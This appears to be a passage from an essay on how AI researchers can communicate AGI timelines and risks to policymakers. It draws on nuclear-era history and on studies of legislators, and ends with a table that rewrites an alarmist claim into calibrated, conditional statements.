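- Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology.
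- Governments do not agree on AI's risks as they agreed on the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.
- There is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies fail and make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, which would have excluded most authors who thought the comparison worthless.

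The role of private companies matters most for what researchers should say. In 1941 a physicist who thought an atomic bomb was feasible had to persuade a government, because only a state could pay for the factories. Today investors can act on a forecast of AGI even if officials ignore it, so a researcher's statement could speed up a race between companies without affecting public spending.

Belfield's lesson depends less on the technology because it concerns how people judge a secretive rival from poor evidence. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a postwar American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials could reasonably see a call for AI safety the same way if it would also lock in an American lead.

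### What persuades policymakers

Researchers have studied officials much less than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of political elites are relatively rare.

The best experiment is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*). Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some described the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. The experiment measured interest in the emails, not votes or budgets, and state legislators do not decide whether to fund a national AGI programme.

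RAND's exercises involve people closer to that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes players responding to an AGI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. According to Rich Girven, RAND has run 52 such sessions with nine scenarios. The sessions are meant to prepare people for a crisis. To learn how a forecast affects decisions, researchers would have to give similar groups the same scenario but vary the dates or the evidence about the rival.

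### One statement, rewritten

Suppose a safety researcher tells a legislator: "AGI is coming by 2030. It could wipe us out, and if we don't build it first, China will." The table separates these claims, using probabilities invented for the example.

| Claim | Rewritten | Reason for the change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | "I know of no law of nature that forbids a machine from matching a well-educated adult at nearly all intellectual work. I am less sure that present methods will produce one." | The original never said what AGI meant or whether it was certain to work | Evidence that the choice of definition can reverse the verdict |
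| Date | "I see a 35% chance of that by the end of 2030 if investment keeps growing, and 20% if it levels off. Two years ago I said 15%." | Others can score a probability, and the condition shows that the date depends on people's choices | Evidence that forecasts have missed badly. Adding the condition is a judgment |
| Cost | "I don't know what a government programme would cost, or whether it would bring the date forward." | The legislator might assume that money could buy an earlier date | Judgment, informed by the effect of costed estimates on the bomb |
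| Danger | "If companies build it with today's safety methods, I see at least a 5% chance that people lose control of it. Independent tests before release could reduce that." | "Could" fits almost any probability, and the original offered nothing to do about the danger | Judgment. Experiments show that warnings of catastrophe raise concern but mobilise few people |
| Rival progress | "I have seen no public evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI, though there could be a secret one. Unexplained data centres, or leading researchers who stopped publishing, would make me think again." | The original asserted a race without evidence | Historical evidence from the bomb and the missile gap. Applying it to AI is a judgment |

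The new version leaves out the advice to build AGI first. That is a policy recommendation, and a researcher who believes in it should argue for it separately.

The rewritten statement is much longer, and a busy legislator may remember only one line of it. The researcher could prepare a short version: "I think there is about a one in three chance of AGI by 2030, nobody can yet be sure of controlling it, and I have seen no evidence that China is racing us to build it."
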